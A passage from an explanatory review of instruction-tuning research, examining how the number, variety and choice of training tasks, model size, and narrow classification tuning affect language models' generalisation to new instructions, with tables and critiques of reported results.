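In the harder version, the model replaces a word in an English sentence and encrypts the replacement by shifting each letter along the alphabet. If the instruction is to replace "cat" with "dog" and shift by one, the model should write "eph". The researchers tuned Llama-2-7B on 40,000 examples, 40% of which contained nothing to replace, and tested it on words absent from tuning. With few rules, it could only return sentences unchanged, like the small models. With more rules, it learned to replace and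 encrypt. In a test with 9,000 rules, removing half the training examples did harm only when they were removed unevenly across the rules.

For the experiment with algebra, they tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, to apply a stated identity to part of a larger expression. Given the rule

$$a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b),$$

the model might have to recognise that $(2x+5)^2-(3y-6)^2$ fits it, with $a = 2x+5$ and $b = 3y-6$, and rewrite that part. This is a greater test of understanding than replacing letters, because the text in the rule never appears in the expression in the same form. The researchers chose the task because the untuned model found it difficult.

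With 50,000 examples in every tuning set, accuracy on unseen identities was 44% with 10 training rules, 49% with 20 and 80% with 40. On more deeply nested expressions, accuracy was 33%, 52% and 58%. Variety helped again, but there was no sign that the model needed hundreds of rules, and ten were enough for substantial success. Pretraining probably explains much of this, since identities such as the difference of two squares appear in many textbooks.

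The researchers also mixed two groups of algebra rules to imitate the training of a specialist model. Examples of the specialised rules were simpler in training than in the test, while the other rules only added variety. Doubling the number of specialised rules from 20 to 40 made almost no difference to accuracy. Raising the number of additional rules from 5 to 40 increased it from about 7% to about 35%. But the additional rules could take up too much of the training set. With 40 additional rules, accuracy rose from 19% to 40% when the ratio of additional to specialised data went from 1:49 to 5:45, then fell to 26% at 10:40.

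### General instructions in code data

Zhang and colleagues expected a similar optimum in real tuning data. They tuned two base models already trained on code, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeQwen, each on 20,000 programming exercises from the OSS-Instruct collection. They then replaced some of the exercises with examples from Alpaca, a collection of general requests and answers. They tested the models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of Python problems, and on stricter versions of both that run more checks on each solution.

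In the main comparison for DeepSeek-Coder, a mixed set of 20,000 examples did better than 75,000 examples of code alone. These are the percentages of problems solved, with the stricter versions marked by a plus sign:

| Tuning data | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 code | 62.2 | 56.7 | 75.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| 18,000 code and 2,000 general | 68.3 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
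| 75,000 code | 66.5 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 61.9 | 66.4 |

The average advantage over the larger set is only 0.7 points, and the scores are identical on two of the four tests. HumanEval has 164 problems, according to *WizardCoder* (2023), so the 1.8-point difference on that test amounts to three problems. The researchers report one score per mixture and no range over repeated runs, so chance could easily explain a gap of this size.

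The training methods probably differed too. The comparison model is from *Magicoder* (2023), which introduced OSS-Instruct and used 75,000 examples of it. Zhang and colleagues trained all of the model's weights in their own runs with 75,000 examples. They contrast this with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights and which they had apparently used for the smaller sets. The result is therefore weak evidence that variety can make up for 55,000 missing examples.

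Comparisons at a fixed dataset size are more informative. Replacing 2,000 of the 20,000 code examples with general ones raised the average by 2.9 points for DeepSeek-Coder and by 2.7 for CodeQwen, from 65.4 to 68.1. Replacing 5,000 removed most of the gain for DeepSeek-Coder, which scored 64.5. At 75,000 examples, a mixture with 2,500 general and reasoning examples reached 68.4, while one with 15,000 reached 65.9, slightly below the score for code alone. General data seems to help only in small amounts, though at least one row of the results looks wrong, because the two base models have identical published scores on all four tests with 16,000 code and 4,000 general examples.

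These tests measure ability on new problems within one task type, Python programming, so they provide little evidence about whether narrow tuning prevents a model from following other instructions. The general examples may also have helped for reasons other than variety. Alpaca overlaps with programming and mathematics in the researchers' map of the datasets, and its answers come from a different source and have a different style.

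### Instruction following in general mixtures

The last experiment measures instruction following directly, in a pretrained model tuned on real data. Zhang and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B on examples from UltraInteract, which consists mainly of mathematics and coding problems. They compared the resulting models with others for which they replaced part of this data with Alpaca or OpenOrca. OpenOrca contains instructions from the FLAN collection with answers written by GPT models. One of their tests was IFEval, a set of more than 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a particular format.

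The scores on IFEval were as follows. The general data made up 10,000 examples of the smallest mixed sets and 20,000 of the others.

| Total examples | UltraInteract only | Part Alpaca | Part OpenOrca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 25.32 | 36.43 | 43.85 |
| 40,000 | 23.99 | 37.13 | 46.25 |
| 60,000 | 22.01 | 31.93 | 46.69 |
| 80,000 | 24.67 | 33.02 | 42.34 |

Training on four times as much mathematics and code data brought no improvement, while models trained on 20,000 examples, half of them from OpenOrca, scored far higher than models trained on any amount of UltraInteract alone. The gap is much too large for a few test items to explain, and it appears at all four sizes. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that adding narrow data does not improve instruction following in a pretrained model.

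The results do not show that general data makes a model better at everything, or that mixing is always worthwhile, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. On their average that leaves out instruction following, the OpenOrca mixture was ahead by 1.8 points at 20,000 examples and 0.7 at 40,000, but behind by 0.7 at 60,000 and 0.4 at 80,000. A different mixture, in which OpenOrca supplied only 10,000 examples, stayed slightly ahead at the larger sizes. These averages need some caution because they are inconsistent with the published overall average. To produce it, instruction following would have to count for about 37% of the total in one row and 79% in another.

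The experiment also cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of other differences between the datasets. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024), which introduced UltraInteract, describes reasoning problems that branch into up to five turns of attempts and feedback. A model tuned on these may learn to answer everything with worked reasoning, which could break a length or format requirement even if the model understood it. OpenOrca contains more kinds of task, but its answers and their style also differ. Alpaca is a general collection too, yet it raised the score much less, so the choice of dataset matters.

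The wording of the answers may itself be important. In *From Macro to Micro*, researchers built tuning sets of equal size, for example 10,000 examples each, and varied their diversity in six ways. Performance correlated more closely with variety in response wording than with broader kinds of variety. To isolate the effect of the instructions, Zhang and colleagues would have needed a single source to write all the answers in one style, for both narrow and varied task sets.

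## Ablations that vary the number and choice of training tasks

All the rewriting rules in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments fit a single template, so those experiments could not test whether training on some kinds of task helps a model with a different kind. Researchers can test this on collections of real tasks by using ablations, experiments that add or remove one part of training and measure how the tuned model changes. The results are harder to interpret than those from the letter-string experiments, because each added dataset brings its own texts, answers and instructions at once.

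### Adding task types to FLAN

In the best-known early ablations, from 2021, Wei and colleagues kept three of FLAN's twelve task types for testing: entailment, commonsense reasoning, and closed-book question answering (answering from memory). They left out two more because these were too similar to the test types, then tuned the model on one to seven of the remaining types, adding those with the most datasets first. The test instructions were therefore new in task type as well as in wording.

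Average performance on the three test types rose with every addition except sentiment classification, and had not levelled off at seven types. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot show how much each type contributed, because the types were always added in the same order. Sentiment classification might have helped more on its own, since it was added to a mixture that already contained larger types. Reading comprehension stayed in the training mixture and closely resembles closed-book question answering, so part of the gain may come from that one resemblance.

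A second experiment kept all seven task types and varied the number of datasets per type and templates per dataset. Using four datasets per type instead of one improved performance by almost 10% on average. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one made very little difference with one dataset per type, and none with four. A model trained on four datasets per type with one template each saw at most 28 instructions, yet it did better than a model trained on one dataset per type with ten templates each, which saw 70. Wei and colleagues had written the extra templates to stop the model from overfitting to a particular wording, and they call the small effect striking. It is less surprising if most templates only reword a question, since paraphrases give a model no additional reason to use the question. The extra datasets also added new texts and answers, so the 10% gain is not purely an effect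 of having more tasks.

Wei and colleagues also removed the instructions from tuning. The model saw only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation, and first received ordinary instructions in the test. The table compares its scores with those of FLAN and the base model. The base model's figures are averages of its published scores on the same datasets. Those scores come from prompts written for GPT-3, so the comparison with the base model is rough.

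| Held-out task type | Base model | Tuned without instructions | Tuned with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 47.0 | 50.5 | 56.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 60.9 | 58.2 | 77.4 |
| Closed-book question answering | 35.9 | 25.5 | 56.6 |
| Translation | 10.0 | 15.0 | 30.7 |
| Average | 38.5 | 37.3 | 55.2 |

Tuning on dozens of tasks without instructions left the model's performance about the same as before tuning. When each training input began with the name of its task and dataset, for example "Translation: WMT'14 to French", the average on ordinary instructions was 46.6. Labels alone therefore gave about half the benefit of full instructions, although they do contain meaningful words. The number of tasks can't explain the differences, because all the tuned models were trained on the same tasks.

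FLAN's gains also depended on the form of the test. Some commonsense and coreference tasks only require the model to finish a sentence, which a base model already does. FLAN beat the base model on only three of seven such datasets.

### From dozens of tasks to thousands

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues ran similar tests on T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that they tuned on 39 datasets. They held out four task types: entailment, sentence completion, coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to) and word sense disambiguation (working out which meaning of a word a sentence uses). Training with just one template per dataset substantially improved on the base model. Raising the average to 5.7 templates per dataset improved the median score across different wordings of the test instruction on eight of the 11 test datasets.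 They then added templates that reverse or otherwise change the task, such as asking for a question that fits a given answer. This brought the average to about eight templates and improved the median on nine of the 11.

This seems to contradict FLAN's result on templates. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their templates are more varied than FLAN's. In one, the user claims to be an administrator of the website Quora and asks whether two posts contain the same question and can be merged. The training and test templates may also have been similar, since both came from the same public collection, so a model trained on more templates would be more likely to have seen something close to the test wording.

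The T0 researchers also increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55. Median scores rose at both steps on all five test datasets that were still unseen. The gap between good and bad prompt wordings narrowed for only one dataset at the first step and two at the second. However, the added datasets were not a neutral sample of tasks, because by the final step they covered every task type held out from T0 except entailment. They included sentence completion, which the researchers had originally held out because it might be too similar to entailment.

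Larger collections let researchers draw training tasks at random. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) set aside 12 task categories, containing 119 English tasks, for testing. They also removed every training task built from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757. They tuned a three-billion-parameter T5 model on random subsets of the training tasks and scored its written answers by their overlap with reference answers. The score grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training tasks, up to the full 757. Each prompt contained two worked examples as well as a definition of the task, so the tests were not strictly zero-shot.

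In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) raised the number of tasks to 1,836, using the collection that had been used to tune Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM into Flan-PaLM. They tuned five sizes of T5 on random subsets of these tasks, starting with eight, and tested the models on MMLU, a held-out set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Scores again rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks, and four of the five models did best with the full collection.

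On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of tasks improves performance by the same amount. Going from 918 tasks to 1,836 helps no more than going from 8 to 16, so each added task helps much less as the total grows. Such a curve also has no sudden jump like the one near 400 rewriting rules. That would make sense if a pretrained model can already follow some instructions before tuning, whereas the small transformers in the rewriting experiments had to learn the whole operation.

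### More tasks or more examples

If every task contributes the same number of examples, adding tasks also adds data. Wang and colleagues varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately. They found that performance stopped improving at only 64 examples per task, so the extra data that comes with extra tasks should hardly matter.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ZeroPrompt*, reached a less clear-cut result. They tuned Chinese models on up to 800 tasks from a company's recorded sales conversations, such as deciding whether a salesperson told the customer about a discount. Most of their experiments used 128 examples per class, but in one they raised this to 1,280 and cut the number of tasks. These are the scores on unseen tasks:

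| Model size (parameters) | 100 tasks, 128 examples per class | 80 tasks, 1,280 examples per class | 800 tasks, 128 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 70.5 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| 12 billion | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

The last two columns have the same total amount of data, so the difference between them comes from the number of tasks. It is 4.8 points for the smallest model, 3.0 for the middle one and only 0.7 for the largest. Between the first two columns, the smallest model gained 12 points from ten times as many examples per class, even though it had 20 fewer tasks. Someone who compared only the first and last columns would have credited the whole 16.8-point gain to the number of tasks, when more examples alone could produce over two-thirds of it.

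Xu and colleagues may disagree with Wang and colleagues about the value of examples because their tests differed. Xu and colleagues mostly tested on new tasks of the same types as the training tasks, taken from the same kinds of conversation. More examples could teach a model a lot about how customers and salespeople talk, which would help with every test task. This knowledge would be less useful in Wang and colleagues' tests, which used separate task categories with no shared source datasets.

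### Model size

In the FLAN study, Wei and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on the same mixture of tasks. Tuning improved the two largest models on held-out task types but made the three smaller ones worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may fill a small model's capacity, leaving no room to learn to follow instructions.

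Later work makes it unlikely that there is a general limit near eight billion parameters. Sanh and colleagues applied T0's training to a three-billion-parameter model, which then did better on held-out tasks than its base model. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, even T5-Base, with 220 million parameters, kept improving on MMLU up to 1,836 tasks. Only T5-Small, with about 60 million, peaked earlier. Their curves compare tuned models with one another, so they do not show that tuning beat the base model at every size. But if 40 tasks could use up the capacity of a model with eight billion parameters, one with 220 million should not have benefited from the last thousand tasks.

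Capacity seems to matter for tasks the model has trained on. Longpre and colleagues included the same eight tasks in every training mixture and also tested the models on them. Performance on these eight peaked when the mixture contained around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and declined less. The trained tasks appear to compete for limited capacity, but performance on MMLU still rose.

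The small models that improved differ from FLAN in more than their training tasks. T5 reads the whole prompt with one network, the encoder, and writes the answer with another, the decoder, and its developers first trained it to fill gaps in text. FLAN has a single network trained only to continue text. Sanh and colleagues name these differences as one likely reason for the conflicting results, along with their more varied templates. Small single-network models can still improve, however. Mistral-7B, which has fewer than eight billion parameters, followed instructions much better in Zhang and colleagues' experiments when its tuning data included general requests.

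Another dispute is whether model size stops mattering once there are enough tasks. Xu and colleagues argue that it matters much less, because the gap between their smallest and largest models shrank from 14.3 points with 100 tasks to 2.1 with 800. Wang and colleagues say their results contradict this, since larger models always did better, even with all 757 tasks. In their experiments, a larger model could partly make up for fewer tasks, and vice versa. A T5 model with 770 million parameters scored 48.0 after tuning on 757 tasks, and one with three billion scored 48.4 after tuning on 128. The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that Xu and colleagues' test was too easy to separate the models. Most of its tasks required only a yes-or-no answer about a short passage, and every model scored close to 90 with 800 tasks.

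### When a smaller collection works better

If the number of tasks mattered most, the largest collection would produce the best model. Longpre and colleagues tuned the same three-billion-parameter T5 on several collections of training tasks. They tested each version without worked examples on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than human raters.

| Tuning collection | Approximate number of tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
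|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,600 | 35.6 | 10.4 |
| Flan 2021 | 62 | 41.4 | 28.1 |
| Flan 2022 | 1,836 | 50.3 | 26.2 |
| Flan 2022 without reversed tasks | Not reported | 41.7 | 18.4 |

A model trained on the 62 datasets from the original FLAN scored higher on both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard than one trained on the roughly 1,600 tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. On BIG-Bench Hard, it also scored slightly higher than a model trained on Flan 2022, which contains both of the smaller collections. Leaving out reversed tasks, such as writing a film review instead of judging one, lowered the MMLU score by 8.6 points but did not change the zero-shot score on the trained tasks.

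The form of the instructions probably explains part of Super-NaturalInstructions' poor results. Its task definitions average 57 words, compared with eight for FLAN's instructions. Models tuned on short instructions also have trouble with long ones. When Wang and colleagues tested T0 on Super-NaturalInstructions' held-out tasks, it scored 32.3, only slightly above its base model's 30.2. Copying the answer from one of the worked examples in the prompt would have scored 28.5. T0 had been tuned on dozens of datasets with varied wording, but little of what it learned carried over to another research group's way of describing a task. Wang and colleagues suspect that its training prompts were too different from theirs.

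Wang and colleagues also varied the form of the prompts in their own collection. A model tuned with task definitions scored 45.0 when tested with definitions alone. A second model, tuned with two worked examples per prompt but no definitions, scored only 22.4 on the same test, although it scored 49.3 when the test prompts contained examples. A third model, tuned with only a short identifier for each task, scored 33.3 with definitions. Training on hundreds of tasks did not teach a model to use definitions if the training prompts indicated the task in another way.

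Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Tasks Are Born Equal*, looked for the training tasks that contribute most to zero-shot generalisation. They found that training on a small number of key tasks, mostly question answering, gives better results than training on the full set, and that removing those tasks from the full set makes results substantially worse. To identify the key tasks without looking at the test tasks, they measured how well training on one task carries over to another. Giving the tasks they identified more weight in tuning improved results across several model sizes.

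Zhou and colleagues argue that question answering helps because it teaches general knowledge useful for many tasks. Another possible explanation comes from the training objective. Reading-comprehension datasets often include several questions about the same passage, so a model has to use the question, while a sentiment dataset repeats the same question for every review. This would also fit FLAN's results, where sentiment classification was the only task type that added no benefit, but none of these experiments separates the effect of knowledge from the effect of having to read the question.

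Adding training tasks at random could also produce smooth curves if only a few of them help with each test task. Suppose that one training task in 200 helps with a particular test task. A random set of 100 tasks then has a 39% chance of including at least one helpful task, and a set of 757 has a 98% chance. Averaged over many test tasks, some helped by more training tasks than others, performance would rise gradually with the number of training tasks, even if the number had no effect of its own. The logarithmic curves therefore do not show that models learn a general skill of following instructions from variety alone.

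### One output format with hundreds of questions

A narrow tuning set usually has both few instructions and few output formats, which makes it hard to tell which of the two causes a failure. In *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning*, Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021) used many instructions but only one output format. They converted 43 classification datasets into "Yes" or "No" questions and wrote 441 different questions, including "Does the tweet contain irony?" and "Is this abstract about Physics?". They tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on these, excluding all datasets similar to the test dataset. The model was therefore tested on instructions with new meanings, in the same output format it was trained on.

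Performance was measured by AUC-ROC, the probability that a text whose correct answer is "Yes" gets a higher score for "Yes" than a text whose correct answer is "No". Guessing gives 50%. The tuned model beat UnifiedQA, a model of the same size already tuned on many question-answering datasets, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The difference was more than one point in the tuned model's favour on about 60% of the questions and in UnifiedQA's favour on 28%.

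Training on classification data can produce a model that handles new questions. The main difference from ordinary single-task tuning may be that the answer depended on the question. A dataset of news topics yields a separate question for each topic, so the same article can require "Yes" to one question and "No" to another. Zhong and colleagues also balanced the two answers for every question, so the model could not learn that some questions usually have the answer "No".

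They did not test whether the model could still write a summary or a translation. Sanh and colleagues say that methods built on a single prompt format typically fail on tasks that the format cannot express. Rank classification and the AUC-ROC score both use only the permitted labels, so neither would reveal such a failure.

Training the model for 100,000 steps instead of 5,000 made it worse at unseen tasks, lowering performance on three test datasets by about three points. The researchers suspect that the model began to memorise which question belongs to which training task, the lookup strategy that small transformers adopt when they have few tasks. It had not memorised individual examples in the standard run, since no combination of text and question appeared twice.

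Pretraining was essential. The same model with random starting weights scored 50.3%, no better than guessing, and pretraining added 23.8 points. Zhong and colleagues take this to mean that pretraining gives the model the ability to classify from a description, and tuning teaches it to use that ability. The result is only weak support for the elicitation account, because the standard run used 160,000 examples, far too few to learn English from. A better comparison would be a model that had learned English from text containing no requests.

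### How near the test tasks are

If tuning mainly teaches skills that transfer to similar tasks, gains should depend on how close the training tasks are to the test. Zhong and colleagues checked this by allowing similar datasets back into training, so that a model tested on hotel reviews, for example, could learn from film reviews. The average gain was only 0.7 points, compared with 6.3 from increasing the model's size from 220 million to 770 million parameters. The researchers suspect that their collection contained too few similar datasets for a larger effect. The normal training set was also not very distant from the test, since a model tested on film reviews still trained on a dataset for recognising emotions such as joy and guilt.

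Similarity between the training and test tasks mattered much more in *ZeroPrompt*. Xu and colleagues held out news classification and entailment, then added other public task types to the training set one after another. Intent classification, which asks what a speaker wants, raised the news score from 17 to 49. Tasks about pairs of sentences lowered it by seven points, and most other types had little effect. Adding news classification itself at the end raised the score from 50 to 81. Entailment also compares two sentences, but the sentence-pair tasks raised its score only from 32 to 37. Intent classification brought it to 39, and nothing else they tried raised it further.

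Intent and news classification both require the model to choose one category from a list, and this shared format may explain the large jump. But sentiment classification and entailment also share a format, in which the model chooses one label from a short fixed list, and adding sentiment data did not improve FLAN's average on held-out task types. That average also covers question answering and commonsense reasoning, so a small gain on entailment could have failed to show up in it.

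Xu and colleagues' tests with the sales conversations point to the same limit. When they held out two of the six types of conversation task, adding training tasks of the other types still considerably improved performance on the held-out types. On the public datasets, whose texts and questions differed from those in the conversation tasks, performance did not rise steadily as they added conversation tasks. For example, it improved for intent classification but not consistently for sentiment. They conclude that scaling up the number of tasks greatly improves zero-shot performance only when the training and test tasks are somewhat similar, and they leave open how to measure that similarity.

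MMLU was held out from tuning in Longpre and colleagues' experiments, but every training mixture, even the smallest, included four question-answering datasets. Good results on MMLU therefore show that a model can answer new questions on new subjects, but not necessarily that it can handle a new task type. FLAN's and Super-NaturalInstructions' tests are stricter because they exclude whole task categories from training.

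Test examples can also appear in the pretraining data. Wei and colleagues looked for FLAN test examples that shared a run of roughly 13 words with the pretraining text, then scored the model again without them. Four datasets overlapped almost completely, which left few examples to compare. One entailment dataset had only 14 clean examples out of 1,000. In that dataset, the shared text was nearly always the passage rather than the statement the model had to judge, so it would not have revealed the answer. Among the other datasets, removing the overlapping examples lowered the score by more than 1% in only two, where the task is to find the best way to continue or complete a text.

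Contamination is less of a problem for comparisons between tuned models than for their absolute scores, because all versions of a model share the same pretraining. It could still distort an ablation if tuning on more tasks makes a model better at retrieving memorised answers. Some of the gain on "unseen" tasks would then come from recall, and checking the full model's test set for overlap with the pretraining data would not show how much.

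## What tuning on a single classification task does to a model

Training on more types of task usually makes a model better at new ones, but tuning on a single classification task can make it worse at other tasks than it was before. A low score on another task could mean that the model answers in the wrong format, applies the rule it learned in training to a different question, or has lost the ability to do the task.

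### Learning the format first

Wang and colleagues tuned a 13-billion-parameter mT5 model on RTE, an entailment dataset with only 2,490 training examples. The tuned model answered "True" when asked for a summary. During tuning, they also tested it on trivia questions, each preceded by one solved example. After 300 training steps, or about eight passes through the dataset, 90% of its answers to these questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its translations from English into German were also "True" or "False".

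Format specialisation can happen quickly because learning the answer format can reduce the loss much more than learning which answer is correct. Suppose the base model gives "True" and "False" a probability of 0.5% each. Its loss on an entailment question is −log 0.005, or about 5.3. If it learns only that the answer is always one of these two words, and gives each a probability of 50%, the loss falls to 0.69. Learning which answer is correct can remove only that remaining 0.69. In this example, format accounts for 87% of the possible improvement, and the model can learn it from every training example.

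To test whether the model learns the format first, Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels in RTE. A model can still learn from the shuffled data to answer "True" or "False", but not which sentence pairs deserve which answer. The researchers then compared the gradients from the real and shuffled data, meaning the directions in which each would change the model's weights. A cosine similarity of 1 means two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. At the start of tuning, the similarity was close to 1, so the model was learning almost nothing from the real data except the format. By step 400, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2, and nearly all the model's answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False".

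### A removable prompt that absorbs the format

If a model learns the format before the task, it may be possible to store the format outside the model. Wang and colleagues do this with a soft prompt, a sequence of 100 trainable vectors placed before the input. The vectors act like words in the prompt but need not correspond to real words. The first stage of training changes only the soft prompt, which absorbs most of the format. In the second stage, the soft prompt stays in place but is fixed, and the model learns the task. The user can then remove the soft prompt for any task that needs a different format.

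The table compares this method with ordinary tuning on RTE. Each test prompt contained one solved example. The measure differs between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Base model | Ordinary tuning | Two-stage tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| Questions from web searches | 9.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| One-sentence summaries (XSum) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
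| English to German | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Another entailment dataset (CB) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |

The two-stage method preserved all of the model's score on question answering and summarisation, and about half of its score on translation. The model scored 92.8% on RTE, compared with 92.1% after ordinary tuning. The base model was poor at most of these tasks, so there was little ability to preserve. But the method also worked with an English version of T5 that was better at trivia. Its trivia score was 34.2 before tuning, 0.02 after ordinary tuning and 33.9 after two-stage tuning.

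The order of training matters. When the researchers trained the soft prompt and the model together, the trivia score fell to 0.75, almost as low as with no soft prompt.

Ordinary tuning on RTE alone reduced the trivia score to 0.15, and tuning on English-to-French translation alone reduced it to 0.03, but ordinary tuning on both together left it at 15.8, about 90% of the base model's score. With two output formats in the training data, the model could no longer answer everything in the same format. Scores for summaries and German translation were still below 1, however. The request for German may have been too similar to the trained request for French, as a model tuned only on French translation answered one request for German in French.

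### Masked or erased

The two-stage method shows that a model can learn entailment without losing its other abilities. It also suggests that ordinary tuning masks some of those abilities instead of erasing them. But the method prevents the damage rather than repairing it, so it cannot show which abilities an ordinarily tuned model retains. Showing that would require recovering an ability from a model that seems to have lost it.

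In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on 100,000 biographies of invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then briefly retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on that other half returned to nearly 100% for copies taken in the first 150 steps, and to 96% for those taken at the end of tuning. The retraining included none of the tested facts, so the model must have kept them.

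In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how tuning can hide knowledge in this way. They tuned the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B on new facts. No new answer shared its first token with an answer to the old facts they were tracking. Each training step moved the model's internal states towards the new answers. Because the states for different questions have much in common, those for the old facts moved too. The model stopped recalling old facts when it had learned almost no new ones, much as mT5 learned the format before it learned entailment.

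Palit and colleagues then removed the strongest direction from each change to the model's weights, which restored most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A slower process, specific to each fact, did cause lasting loss. In small models trained from scratch, the sudden collapse happened only when the new answers came from one part of the vocabulary, while answers drawn from all of it caused gradual forgetting.

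A dataset with only two possible answers is an extreme case of such concentration, so tuning on it should at first hide far more of the model's abilities than it erases. However, both studies measured recall of facts, and the same mechanism may not explain why a model stops writing summaries.

### Tuning on classification and tuning on writing

Yang and colleagues tuned separate copies of Llama-2-7B on three classification tasks (sentiment, paraphrase detection and entailment) and two writing tasks (summarisation and question writing), with 2,000 examples per task. The copies tuned on classification scored almost zero on both writing tasks, even with solved examples in the prompt, and mostly produced classification labels. The copies tuned on writing generally kept their performance on classification, and tuning on summarisation improved entailment scores.

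The prompts were partly responsible for the failure to generalise. In the first version, the prompts for all tasks began with the same symbols, which may have led the models to respond to a new task as if it were the trained one. With prompts that began differently, the model tuned on sentiment started to produce usable summaries, but it still failed to write questions.

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) found the same asymmetry in OLMo-1B. Tuning on classification lowered scores on writing tasks by 61.4% on average, while tuning on writing changed classification scores by only 0.3%, not statistically different from zero. They report consistent results for Llama-3-8B. One explanation they offer is that classification is a special case of writing, so a model that can still write can also produce a label.

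The evidence that tuned models keep their classification ability is weaker than the evidence that their writing gets worse. Both studies used rank classification, which hides format errors. Sun and Dredze also point out that their base model performed at chance on the classification tasks, so a tuned model could match it without being able to do them. When Wang and colleagues tuned mT5 on French translation and had it write out its answers, its accuracy on the CB entailment test fell from 46% to 16%. That test has only 56 questions, and the model stayed at chance on a second True/False test, so this one sign of damage doesn't establish a general result.

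Including solved examples in the training prompts may reduce the problem. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, models tuned on classification this way did better at writing tasks than models tuned without the examples. But when Wang and colleagues added one solved example to each RTE training prompt, the trivia score was still only 0.03. The studies used different models and training sets, and neither paper explains why the results disagree.

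### New label words

A model can also fail when the task is familiar and only the words for the answers change. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners*, tested this on T0, which had been tuned on dozens of datasets. On entailment questions with the options "yes", "no" and "maybe", T0 chose mostly "yes" and "no", the labels used in its training, even with rank classification.

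Their remedy reverses the prediction. A standard model chooses the label *y* that is most probable given the instruction *s* and the input *x*. The reversed model chooses the label that makes the instruction most probable:

$$\text{standard: } \arg\max_y\, p(y \mid s, x) \qquad\qquad \text{reversed: } \arg\max_y\, p(s \mid x, y)$$

By Bayes' rule, choosing the label that makes the instruction most probable is the same as choosing the most probable label given the instruction and input, if all labels are equally probable given the input alone. Ye and colleagues assume this for simplicity. The two methods differ in training because the reversed model reads the label and writes the instruction, so training does not raise the probability of particular label words.

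At first, the reversed model produced the instruction whether or not the label was correct. We would expect this from the information argument when the input alone reveals which instruction goes with it. Ye and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a loss term that penalises the model for producing the instruction after a wrong label.

They then tested the models with 20 equivalent pairs of label words, such as "yes"/"no" and "agree"/"disagree". They measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On RTE, which was new to both models, a reversed model with three billion parameters beat the 11-billion-parameter T0 by 19.7 points on average. On two datasets that both had trained on, it led by 26.6 points for film reviews and 31.9 for paraphrases. Standard models usually did best with the label words used in training, so they had learned these tasks but could not reliably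 express the answers in other words.

With the same training data and model size, reversed training raised average accuracy on 14 varied new tasks from 43.8% to 48.6%. But on RTE with the usual labels, the 11-billion-parameter reversed model scored lower than T0 (72.2 compared with 80.9). Ye and colleagues tested reversed training only on tasks with a list of permitted answers, so their results do not show whether it helps with summarisation or translation.

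Another way to stop a model relying on fixed label meanings is to keep changing them. *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025) describes shuffling the class definitions throughout the training of models that take speech and text, so "neutral" might mean approval in one batch and criticism in the next. The model has to read the definition in the prompt to know which label to give. Yin and colleagues' image classifiers needed shuffled labels for the same reason.

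### Applying the trained rule to a new question

A model tuned on a single classification task can use the right format and still answer the wrong question. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, found that classifiers tuned on one question improve on related questions but can keep applying the trained rule when asked a new one. They also found that later training on general instruction data largely fixes this problem.

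If the answers to two questions about film reviews agree 70% of the time, a model that keeps answering the question it was tuned on scores 70% on the other, which can be mistaken for partial success. If the new prompt asks whether a review is negative, a model that still judges whether it is positive gets every answer wrong.

A trained rule can also fail when the question stays the same but the texts change. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, added 2,000 correctly labelled examples to a model's tuning data, each asking whether a person or an AI had written a news text. The model became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it tended to rate human chat messages as more likely to be AI-written than AI chat messages.

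Laubrock also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal states as input. The tuned model's judgements of chat messages followed those of a probe trained on the base model's representations of news texts, which suggests that the model was applying a rule that works for news. Tuning had barely changed the information that probes could find in the model's representation of the texts, so the model seems to have misused information that it still had.

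### Loss of the ability itself

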